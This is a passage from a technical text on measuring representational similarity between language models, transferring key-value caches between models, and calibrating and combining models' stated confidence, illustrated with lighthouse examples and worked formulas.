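Suppose an experimenter gives both models the same hundred sentences about lighthouses and records the activations of one layer in each. The sender might produce 4,096 numbers per sentence and the receiver 2,560, so the activations can't be compared number by number. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks of different sizes by measuring the distances between activations for different colours within each network, then comparing those distances across networks. The usual measures for language models work on the same principle.

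*Nearest-neighbour overlap* measures whether two models place the same sentences close together. For each sentence $i$, the experimenter lists the $k$ closest sentences in model A, $N_A(i)$, and in model B, $N_B(i)$, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

If two of the three sentences closest to "the lamp went dark in 1948" are the same in both models, that sentence scores 2/3. The average score for unrelated models would be about $k/(n-1)$ with $k$ neighbours and $n$ sentences, or 0.03 for three neighbours among a hundred sentences.

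*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the relations between all the sentences, including distant ones. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each of A's numbers, and let $Y$ be the same for B. After subtracting the average from each column, the experimenter calculates

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

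where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if someone rotates either model's numbers or multiplies them all by a constant.

Here is a small example with four sentences, in which model A computes two numbers for each sentence and model B only one:

| Sentence | A, first number | A, second number | B |
|---|---|---|---|
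| The lamp was dark in 1940 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lamp was dark in 1960 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| The lamp was lit in 1940 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| The lamp was lit in 1960 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The columns already average zero. $Y^{\top}X$ is $(4, 0)$, so the numerator is 16. $X^{\top}X$ has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{32}$, and $Y^{\top}Y$ is 4. CKA is therefore $16/(4\sqrt{32})$, or about 0.71. Model B separates dark lamps from lit ones, as A does, but doesn't separate the years.

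Suppose a third model, C, assigns the four sentences the values −1, −1, 1 and 1. Its CKA with B is exactly 1, although every sign is reversed. If these numbers measured how strongly a model accepts each sentence, B and C would disagree about all four and still get a perfect score. Their nearest neighbours would also match, because the distances between sentences are the same in both models.

CKA can also be high by accident. If both tables contain unrelated random numbers, with $n$ sentences and $p$ columns each, the numerator is about $np^2$ and the denominator about $np^2+n^2p$, so the score is close to

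$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

For a hundred sentences, the expected score between unrelated models is 0.5 with 100 columns and 0.9 with 900. Larger models usually compute more numbers per token, so their scores could rise with size even if they had nothing in common. The expected neighbour overlap between unrelated models doesn't depend on the number of columns.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, report an average CKA of 0.904 and a neighbour overlap of 0.562 among 29 language models. Researchers using other models and texts have found average CKA closer to 0.6, so a score needs a baseline from the same models and sentences.

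### Whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about such scores. The researchers found that models' states became more alike as the models grew larger and more capable, even when one model handled text and the other images. They proposed that this happens because the models increasingly approximate the structure of one underlying reality. Landau and Keren point out a more modest reading, in which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. On that reading, a travel article copied by web pages in both developers' training data could make their models more alike, even if the article was wrong.

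In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić proposed an "Aristotelian" view of the convergence. As Landau and Keren summarize it, larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and many of the reported convergence effects disappeared after a correction for this. The remaining agreement was mostly about local neighbourhoods. Two models may therefore place the same sentences close to the one about the dark lamp, but differ in where they place lighthouses as a whole relative to railways.

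Correcting for size doesn't remove similarity that comes from the models' shared design, but comparing them with untrained models can show how large that similarity is. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions with random weights were more alike, at 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training (0.592) than with it (0.435), so the random-number effect can't be the whole explanation.

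Usama and Chang conclude that a common architecture makes models similar from the start and that training drives them apart. This is probably right about overall similarity, but training may reduce similarity based on wording while adding similarity based on meaning. Untrained models could group problems by their wording, because they all combine the tokens of a prompt in roughly the same way. Training could replace some of this similarity with a smaller amount that depends on meaning. To separate the two, an experimenter would need sentences whose wording and meaning vary independently, such as paraphrases and near-identical sentences with opposite meanings.

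Higher similarity didn't indicate agreement, either. In the middle layers, CKA averaged 0.951 on problems where two models gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same one. It was also higher on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. Usama and Chang don't explain why these figures are so much higher than the overall 0.612, so the figures are best compared only with each other.

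The similarity also depended on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The sender and receiver might therefore encode the lighthouse question in much the same way but then process it differently.

### Why similar structure can arise

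In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (October 2026), Doshi, Zhou and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't require the models' texts to share any words. They invented pairs of languages in which each sentence is generated from a tree of hidden symbols. The upper levels of the tree, which represent meaning, follow the same rules in both languages, while the lower levels use different rules and symbols. A sentence and its translation therefore share the upper part of a tree but have no tokens in common.

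The best way to predict the next token in these languages is known exactly. A model first works up the tree from the tokens it has read, calculating probabilities for the hidden symbols at each level, and then works back down to the next token. If successive layers carry out these steps in order, the middle layers contain the shared upper levels, and translations should look most alike there.

Small transformers trained on the languages behaved roughly as predicted. The similarity peaked in the middle layers and was stronger when the languages shared more levels. It also appeared between separate models each trained on only one of the two languages, the case closest to two models with different training distributions. In Olmo 3, the similarity between English and Polish sentences varied across layers in much the same way.

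Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar neighbourhoods from *alignment*, in which two languages encode the same information along the same directions in a model's activations. A classifier trained on one language works on the other only if they are aligned. In their experiments, alignment arose when the training text included enough sentences that mixed the languages. No such sentences connect the coordinates of two separately trained models, so a classifier trained on one model can be useless on the other even if their neighbourhoods match. A translator would have to map one model's coordinates to the other's.

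The theory shows that shared structure in the data is enough to produce similar states. It doesn't establish how much structure two real collections of text share, because Doshi and colleagues built the shared structure into their languages. The structure also doesn't have to be true. If two collections consistently describe the same fictional island, models trained on them could represent the island similarly.

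As Landau and Keren object, similarity alone doesn't settle what a state represents. In the case of two islands with the same name, the models' states could have a CKA of 1 and still be about different lighthouses. Landau and Keren also discuss Donald Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. On theories that derive content from evolutionary history, Swampman's states represent nothing, and it is unclear how an artificial system's states could represent anything. On the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account, an artificial system's states can acquire content as the system learns from feedback and the states come to guide successful behaviour. Similarity scores don't measure whether a state guides successful behaviour.

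### What a key-value cache contains

The state that developers most often transfer is the key-value cache. At each layer, a model computes two lists of numbers for every token it reads. The *key* affects how strongly later tokens draw on this one, and the *value* is what they take from it. A later token has a *query*, $q$, which the model compares with the earlier keys $k_i$:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad \text{result}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

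where $d$ is the length of a key and $v_i$ is the value of token $i$. If two earlier tokens have scores $q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}$ of 2 and 0, the model gives the first a share of 0.88 and the second 0.12. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new token.

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. Its cache therefore contains 36 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 73,728, numbers per token. In one set of experiments, the cache for an average question took up 27 to 30 megabytes, while the text messages it replaced took up 3 to 4 kilobytes.

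A model normally can't use another model's cache unchanged, because its queries are fitted to its own keys. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, showed this with two models of 200 million weights that differed only in their random starting values. When one continued a text from the other's cache, its average loss per token rose from 3.09 to 4.94, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 6.4. A learned linear map that first expanded the cache to at least eight times its width brought the loss back to 3.09. The two models evidently encoded the text in related ways but in different coordinates.

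### Translating a cache step by step

*See What I See, Know What I Think* describes an adapter that converts the cache of one particular sender for one particular receiver. It works in four steps:

1. It pairs each of the receiver's layers with a sender layer at about the same relative depth. With 40 layers in the sender and 36 in the receiver, layer 18 of the receiver gets its cache from layer 20 of the sender.
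2. It removes the sender's marks of position. The models used here record where a token stands by rotating its key, and the adapter undoes this rotation.
3. A small neural network converts each key, and another converts each value. Every group in every receiver layer has its own pair of networks, along with a learned number between 0 and 1 that scales their output.
4. It rotates the new keys according to the receiver's convention and puts the result in the receiver's cache.

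Training has two phases. In the first, both models read the same text, and the adapter learns to convert the sender's cache into the one the receiver computed. In the second, the receiver writes solutions to problems using the translated cache, and training adjusts the adapter to make correct solutions more probable. Half the time, the receiver is also given the problem.

An adapter that did the first phase perfectly would give the receiver exactly the cache it would have computed by reading the text itself. If the sender read only the lighthouse question, the receiver would answer as it would have done alone, and the sender's 0.8 would not be passed on. The sender can therefore change the answer only through reconstruction errors or the second phase. Dery and colleagues similarly note that exact reconstruction would limit the receiver to its original performance. They trained their adapters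 mainly to help the receiver predict the rest of a text, and giving more weight to reconstruction made the results worse.

### A shared space for several models

An adapter of this kind works in only one direction for one pair of models. Dery and colleagues instead gave each model one adapter that writes to a common space and another that reads from it, so each model needs only two adapters, however many models there are. The Knowledge Interchange Format reduces the number of translators in the same way.

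To test whether the space was really shared, they trained adapters for three models and then added a fourth. They trained the fourth model's adapters only on exchanges with the second and third. The first and fourth models could still use each other's caches, though with slightly worse results than pairs whose adapters had been trained together.

One experiment directly tested the effect of different training text. Dery and colleagues took a model trained on English, Spanish and Russian and trained one copy further on Spanish alone and another on Russian alone. The Spanish model read the beginning of a text, and the Russian model continued a Russian translation of it using the Spanish model's converted cache. They report that the adapters learned a good common space for this pair too. Both models started from the same trained model, which may have made it easier to translate between their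 caches. All the models in the study had between 100 and 400 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

### Transfer without training

Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, avoids adapters by averaging the two caches. Both models read the same question, and the receiver answers from

$$\theta\,C_{\text{sender}}+(1-\theta)\,C_{\text{receiver}},$$

where $\theta$ is the sender's share. This is possible only if the caches have the same number of layers, groups and numbers per group. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B meet this condition, as do Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B, but most pairs from different developers wouldn't.

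With equal shares of the two models' caches, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 78.0 to 86.6 percent. Qwen3-8B alone got 85.0 percent. The best share varied. Qwen3-0.6B improved on a similar test with 20 percent of the larger model's cache, but with equal shares it scored well below what it got alone.

Replacing the receiver's whole cache tests more directly whether it can use the sender's states, because none of its own remain. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored 83 percent with Qwen3-8B's cache, compared with 87 percent with its own. With Qwen3-4B's cache, Qwen3-8B dropped from 91 to 39 percent. The two smaller models fell to about 24 percent, roughly chance for four options. Direct reuse therefore requires matching cache shapes, but matching shapes are far from sufficient, and a pair may work in only one direction.

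### Comparing the systems

Models often need to exchange information because they have read different documents. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by dividing the evidence for each question between the models. An adapter summarizes both models' caches, combines the summaries, and uses the result to compute a separate correction for each position in the receiver's cache. The receiver adds these corrections to its original cache.

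| System | Models tested | Training | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *See What I See, Know What I Think* | Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B in all six directions; Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B | One adapter per direction | Text from the sender | On competition mathematics, 6 to 22 points better for the Qwen3 pairs; on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Redux, worse for all six |
| Dery and colleagues | Gemma-2 models with 100 to 400 million weights | Two adapters per model | The receiver's own cache | Similar or slightly better prediction of the following text; no comparison with text messages |
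| Khare | Qwen3-8B with 4B, and 1.7B with 0.6B, in both directions | None, but the cache shapes must match | A one-sentence hint from the sender | 1.5 to 2.8 points better from 8B to 4B; 0.3 to 2.1 points worse from 4B to 8B |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B in all nine combinations | One adapter per combination | Text from the sender | 3.5 points better on average; slightly worse on one of five datasets |

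The text baselines differ too much to rank the systems. Khare's hint is a single sentence, and the results use the value of $\theta$ that did best on the test questions. Equal shares already beat the hint from 8B to 4B, though. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In one part of *See What I See, Know What I Think*, the receiver couldn't see the question or the answer options. It scored near chance on multiple-choice tests when it received text messages, but did well when it received caches. The sender could have avoided this problem with text by copying the question into its message.

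### How much of the gain comes from the sender

Adapters learn from many examples, and what they learn can improve the receiver even if the sender contributes little. The results for Qwen3-4B in *See What I See, Know What I Think* suggest that this happened. The table shows its accuracy in percent when it could see the question and also received either a text or a translated cache:

| Sender | School mathematics, text | School mathematics, cache | Competition mathematics, text | Competition mathematics, cache | Medicine, text | Medicine, cache |
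|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4 | 91.8 | 63.2 | 83.4 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.6 | 91.1 | 60.2 | 82.6 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 90.4 | 46.2 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

The receiver scored 82.4, 44.2 and 47.7 percent on its own. Texts from Mistral-7B made it worse at school mathematics, but Mistral's cache helped almost as much as the caches of the two Qwen3 models. The choice of sender therefore made a large difference with text and very little with caches.

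The senders had also only read the problems, not solved them, when they passed on their caches. But the adapters had trained on solutions that the receiver wrote to school mathematics, algebra and science questions after being shown the answers. Much of the gain in mathematics probably came from this training.

Other results suggest the same. In a separate run, Qwen3-4B received its own cache without an adapter and scored 91.7 percent on school mathematics, about the same as with a cache from a larger model. When it was also given the question, it did nearly as well after the experimenters erased all but 10 of the cache's 288 groups. Without the question, it needed most of them. When Dery and colleagues sent a model's cache into the shared space and straight back to the same model, its predictions improved, although no other model was involved.

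Divided evidence makes a better test, because the receiver then lacks something that the sender has. In one experiment, two senders each read one of the documents needed to answer a question, and a third model answered it. Qwen3-4B gave exactly the right answer 56 percent of the time when it received translated caches from Qwen3-8B, compared with 24 percent when it received the complete documents as text. The caches must have conveyed some of the evidence, but extra information can't explain the difference, because the text contained the same evidence. The adapter had trained on about 20,000 questions of this kind, while the receiver in the text condition had no such training.

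A control would be to train an adapter the same way, then give it the cache of an irrelevant document. If the receiver did almost as well as with the right document, the sender's evidence would explain little of the gain. In their ablations, Liu and colleagues removed parts of their adapter that use the receiver's cache, but didn't include this comparison.

### When the receiver shares the belief

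Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models organize their inputs, and a task score measures how well the receiver performs with the sender's help. Neither establishes that the receiver has acquired the sender's belief. That requires that a change in the sender's belief produce the corresponding change in the receiver, and that the receiver's new state affect its inferences, choices and response to evidence.

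Usama and Chang's experiments show that models can share information but make little use of it. They trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether it would answer correctly, then applied the probes to other models. The predictions were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed 1.5 percent of the answers to problems that every model had solved, and 5.5 percent in a larger set that most models had solved.

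The result is weaker evidence than it looks that models ignore what they share. The first figure comes from only five problems, and the method would miss information that a linear probe can't find. A signal that an answer is likely to be correct is also different from the information that produces the answer, so a model could lose the signal and still have that information. Switching off single attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare queries with keys, changed up to 63 percent of the answers in one model, but this may have disrupted many things besides the shared information.

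An experimenter could write two versions of the travel article that differ only in the lighthouse's closing date, 1948 or 1955. The sender reads one version, and the receiver gets the translated cache and the question but not the article. If the receiver's answer matches the version the sender read, the cache has passed on the date. The experimenter would then ask the receiver whether ships could have steered by the light in 1953, and have it plan a voyage for that year. As a control, the experimenter could send the cache of an article about a town library, which should not change the receiver's answers.

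This would test a belief that the sender got from its prompt. A belief from the sender's training is harder to transfer, because the cache contains only what the model computes from its prompt. To test this, an experimenter could fine-tune two copies of the sender on different closing dates and give both the same question, which mentions neither date. Any consistent difference in the receiver's answers would have to come from the copies' weights, through the cache. None of the four systems has been tested this way.

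Even a receiver that passes may misinterpret the sender's terms. An adapter trained to imitate the receiver's own cache will tend to replace the sender's meaning of "out of service" with the receiver's. The theorem about natural latents guarantees a translation only under certain conditions, and neither a similarity score nor a task score tests for them. The experimenter would therefore still have to ask about observations, such as whether the lamp was burning.

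The receiver may also get the sender's estimate without the evidence that supports it. Something similar happened when steering changed a model's answer about a coin but new tosses soon undid the change. To check for this, the experimenter could repeat the test with the invented coast, but let only the sender read the record of 64 lighthouses and give the receiver the translated cache. Both models would then read about 16 more lighthouses. If the receiver's estimate moved much further than the sender's, the receiver would have received the estimate but not the evidence behind it.

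## Putting stated confidence on a common scale

A sender usually states its confidence in text, either as a word such as "likely" or as a number such as 90%. A receiver can misread either one, because models attach different probabilities to the same words and the numbers they give are often too high. A developer can correct for both problems by checking how often the sender is right when it uses a given word or number.

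### What models mean by "likely"

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability each of eleven expressions conveys. They compared the answers with averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and nearly all gave 0, 50 and 100 percent for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

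The models tended to read the other expressions as more probable than people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 percent among people. People also disagree with each other about this word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use and interpret it for probabilities from 17 to 89 percent. The models may inflate negative words such as "unlikely" slightly more, but that difference was only about two percentage points and could be due to chance.

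Some models also used words much less consistently than others. Petridis and colleagues gave each model random numbers from 0 to 100 and asked for a word that fits each one, then asked in a separate query what number the word stands for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama3-8B. A model that always answered 50 would have been off by 25 on average, so a probability word from some small models may be a very poor guide to the number it was chosen to express.

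Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but increased the differences between models. It also caused new mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B once gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent because it estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

A model may use a word differently in its own answers from how it defines the word when asked. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied seven models' use of such words in answers to questions on mathematics, science, medicine and other subjects. They compiled human values for 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. For each model, they then fitted new values that best predicted which of its answers were right. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions:

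| Expression | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The fitted values are probably not literal frequencies. A value of 0 would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it said "likely". All the values published for this comparison are also multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that they are positions on a rescaled range. Their order is more informative. Answers with "very likely" were less reliable than answers with "I think", although people take "very likely" to express more confidence. The order is uncertain for rare expressions, because the method makes up for missing data by pulling the values of similarly spelled expressions together.

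Human values can therefore mislead a receiver. When Duan and colleagues used them to score GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only 41 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Fitted values raised this to about 60 percent. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for others on science questions, with rates of 60 to 72 percent, so the models' usage partly overlaps.

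Numerical confidence can be just as unreliable. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while having them play different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. The match between stated confidence and accuracy changed drastically with the role. Training text may contribute to differences between models. In the text collections they examined, the number 100 was exceptionally common in newspaper articles, while 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. They couldn't confirm that the models had trained on these collections.

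### Measuring calibration

Suppose a sender gives probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$ that its answers to $N$ questions are right, and let $y_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy among answers with similar confidence. The developer sorts the answers into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and calculates

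$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the average stated probability. The *Brier score* measures the error on each question separately:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

If a sender states 90% confidence on 100 questions and is right on 70, its ECE is 0.20. Its Brier score is $(70\times 0.1^2+30\times 0.9^2)/100$, or 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% every time. Reading each 90% as 70% would lower the ECE on these questions to zero and the Brier score to 0.21.

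A low ECE doesn't show that a sender can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tried to predict which of Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions were right. A baseline that used only the overall share of right answers in the training data had an ECE of 0.04. A probe trained and tested in French had a worse ECE of 0.12, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 82 percent of the time, while the baseline did no better than chance.

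The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. If half of a group of lighthouses closed before 1950, a model that gives each one a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. Another model might give 0.9 to half of the lighthouses and 0.1 to the rest. If 90% of the first set and 10% of the second closed before 1950, its ECE would also be zero, but its Brier score would be 0.09.

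### Fitting a map from statements to outcomes

A developer can use questions with known answers to find out what a sender's statements are worth:

1. Collect questions from the domain of use, such as the closing dates of a few hundred lighthouses with good records.
2. Put each question to the sender in a fresh conversation, with the same instructions and language as in actual use, and record its answer and exact statement of confidence.
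3. Use some of the questions to fit a map from each statement to how often the sender is right when it makes that statement.
4. Test the map on the remaining questions.

If the sender is right on 70 of the 100 questions for which it says 90%, the developer reads "90%" as about 0.70. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}}\approx 0.046,$$

so the long-run frequency is probably between 0.61 and 0.79. Halving this uncertainty would take four times as many questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, so the uncertainty is larger if the sender learned many of the dates from the same guidebook.

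Suppose the sender says 90% on another 100 questions, held back for testing, and is right on 66. The map's estimate of 0.70 is off by 0.04, while the stated 90% is off by 0.24. The 0.04 difference between the two sets could easily be chance. The same procedure works for words. If the sender is right on 55 of the 80 questions where it says "likely", the developer reads "likely" as about 0.69, almost the same as this sender's "90%".

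Counting works less well if the sender uses many different numbers, because each may occur only a few times. The developer can then fit a curve to all of them together. *Platt scaling* uses

$$p'=\sigma\bigl(w\,\text{logit}(p)+b\bigr),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $p$ is the stated probability, $p'$ is the corrected one, and the developer chooses $w$ and $b$ to predict the known outcomes as well as possible. *Temperature scaling* uses a single number $T$:

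$$p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(p)}{T}\right).$$

A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. A temperature of about 2.59 turns 0.90 into 0.70 and 0.60 into 0.54. But temperature scaling can't move a probability across 0.5, so it can't correct a sender that is right on only 45 percent of the questions to which it assigns 60% confidence. Platt scaling with $w=0.585$ and $b=-0.438$ turns 0.90 into 0.70 and 0.60 into 0.45. It also turns 0.75 into about 0.55, even if the sender never gave that probability during the test.

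In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on five models' answers to three sets of questions. They had three of the models rate how confident every answer sounded, then fitted the maps on 30 percent of each set and tested them on the rest. Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error from 0.280 to 0.109, and temperature scaling reduced it to 0.127.

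A well-fitted map can't add information that the sender's statements lack. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, the models sounded 84 percent confident on average but were right 56 percent of the time, and they sounded no more confident when right than when wrong. A well-fitted map would therefore assign a probability of about 0.56 to almost every statement.

For ten models, a common scale requires ten maps, each from one model's stated confidence to how often it is right, whereas translating directly from each model to every other would require 90. The Knowledge Interchange Format also requires a second set of converters, from the shared format back to each system, but a receiver can use a probability such as 0.70 directly. Direct translation would also preserve overconfidence. If the sender's "likely" and the receiver's "probable" both go with answers that are right half the time,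 translating one as the other is accurate but doesn't show the receiver how often the sender is right.

The developer can save work by giving all ten models the same test questions. But a map may be valid only for the subject and language in which the developer fitted it, so ten models could need 60 maps to cover three subjects in two languages.

### When a map stops working

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models on the same questions in English and other languages. The models returned a probability for each possible answer rather than stating their confidence in words, but a map for these probabilities can fail in the same way as one for stated confidence. Averaged over 13 other languages, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

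The researchers also set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95 percent of the English answers above it were right, then used the same threshold in the other languages. The table shows the averages for some of them, with changes in percentage points:

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
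| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

Errors among the accepted answers thus rose from 5 to 10 percent in Tamil. The mismatch also varied by subject. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on average, but on safety questions in Swahili, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on the underlying model. In Tamil, eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost about 14 to 18 points, while the other 17 lost about 3 to 6.

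New data from the target language corrected much of the problem. Choosing a new threshold for each language from 50 labelled questions brought the accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7 percent, and using 500 questions brought it to 94.9 percent. Fitting a temperature for each language on 500 questions lowered the calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 percent. Reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident.

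But restoring 95 percent accuracy in Tamil meant accepting only 60 percent of the answers, compared with 85 percent in English. This was partly because the models' confidence had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this for yes-or-no questions, since it leaves the order of the probabilities unchanged.

If a developer uses a language model to translate the English test questions, a map fitted to the translations could make the sender look more reliable than it is on questions that people write. Du and colleagues compared human and language-model translations of the same questions. In all 23 comparisons, the 25 models did better on average with the language model's translation. On reading comprehension in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with the language model's.

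Changing the subject of the questions causes similar problems. Yeh and colleagues applied maps fitted to one set of questions to the other two, and on average every map still reduced the calibration error. But on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, a map fitted to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, reduced the error by only 12.2 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for TruthfulQA's own map and 35.0 percent for the map from SQuAD 2.0.

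The likely reason is that the models were overconfident to different degrees on the two benchmarks. On MMLU, they sounded 78 percent confident and were right 72 percent of the time, while on TruthfulQA, they sounded 83 percent confident and were right 49 percent of the time. A map fitted to a gap of 6 points makes too small a correction for a gap of 34 points. SQuAD 2.0, with a gap of 28 points, was a better match for TruthfulQA.

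A map can fail even if the sender uses its words in the same way as before. Let $s$ be a statement such as "90%". The odds that an answer with this statement is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose the sender answers 60% of questions about British lighthouses correctly, and 70% of those for which it gives 90% confidence. Suppose also that it answers only 40% of questions about Greek lighthouses correctly, but gives 90% confidence for the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong answers as before. When it gives 90% confidence for an answer about Greek lighthouses, the probability that the answer is right is then about 51%.

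Kyriakou and colleagues suggest that a change of this kind affected their probe. After training in French, the probe still ranked answers in other languages fairly well, but its calibration became much worse in some settings. A developer who knows how accurate the sender is in the new domain can correct the map with the formula above, if the sender still uses its words the same way. Checking this requires labelled questions from the new domain. A new version of the sender, or a new role in its instructions, also requires a new test.

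### Questions with no known answer

A map is most useful for questions that nobody has answered yet, but the developer can fit it only to questions with known answers. For forecasts, the developer can record the sender's statements and wait for the outcomes. Other questions may never be answered, such as when a lighthouse closed if the harbour office's records burned.

The developer then has to assume that the sender is as reliable on this question as on similar ones with known answers. This is often too optimistic, because well-documented lighthouses are more likely to appear in the training text. A better test would use obscure lighthouses whose dates somebody has found in an archive that isn't online. If the sender's "90%" answers are right 70 percent of the time for famous lighthouses and 50 percent of the time for obscure ones, 0.50 is the better reading for a lighthouse without records.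 If the developer can't find comparable questions, passing on the original statement labeled as untested is better than converting it into a precise probability.

### Why calibrated models can disagree

Yeh and colleagues note that two models can both be perfectly calibrated on average over many questions and still give very different probabilities for the same question. Calibration requires that about 80 percent of the cases to which a model gives 0.8 turn out to be true, but the two models don't have to give 0.8 to the same cases.

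Suppose 500 of 1,000 lighthouses closed before 1950. The sender's only evidence about each lighthouse is whether staff records suggest it closed, and the receiver's is whether ships' logs do. Each source is correct for 80 percent of the lighthouses that closed and 80 percent of those that didn't, and their errors are independent. Each model assigns closure a probability of 0.8 if its source suggests it and 0.2 otherwise. The sender therefore assigns 0.8 to 500 lighthouses, of which 400 closed, so it is perfectly calibrated, and so is the receiver.

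For 80 of the lighthouses that closed and 80 of those that didn't, the staff records suggest a closure and the ships' logs suggest the opposite. The sender assigns each of these 160 lighthouses a 0.8 probability of closure, and the receiver assigns 0.2. Half of them closed, so someone with both sources would give each a probability of 0.5. Recalibrating either model separately wouldn't remove the disagreement, because each probability is already correct given that model's data.

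## Deciding how far the receiving model should change its belief

Suppose tests have shown that the sender and the receiver are each right about 80 percent of the time when they give a probability of 0.8. The receiver assigns a probability of 0.8 to the lighthouse closure, then learns that the sender does too. Whether the receiver should become more confident depends on how much the two models rely on the same evidence.

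### Counting one source twice

A source that is right 80 percent of the time is four times as likely to report a closure before 1950 when there was one as when there wasn't. If the receiver starts at even odds, one such report raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second report from an equally reliable source that investigated separately multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 0.94. But if both reports repeat the same travel article, the probability should stay at 0.80, because moving to 0.94 would count the article twice.

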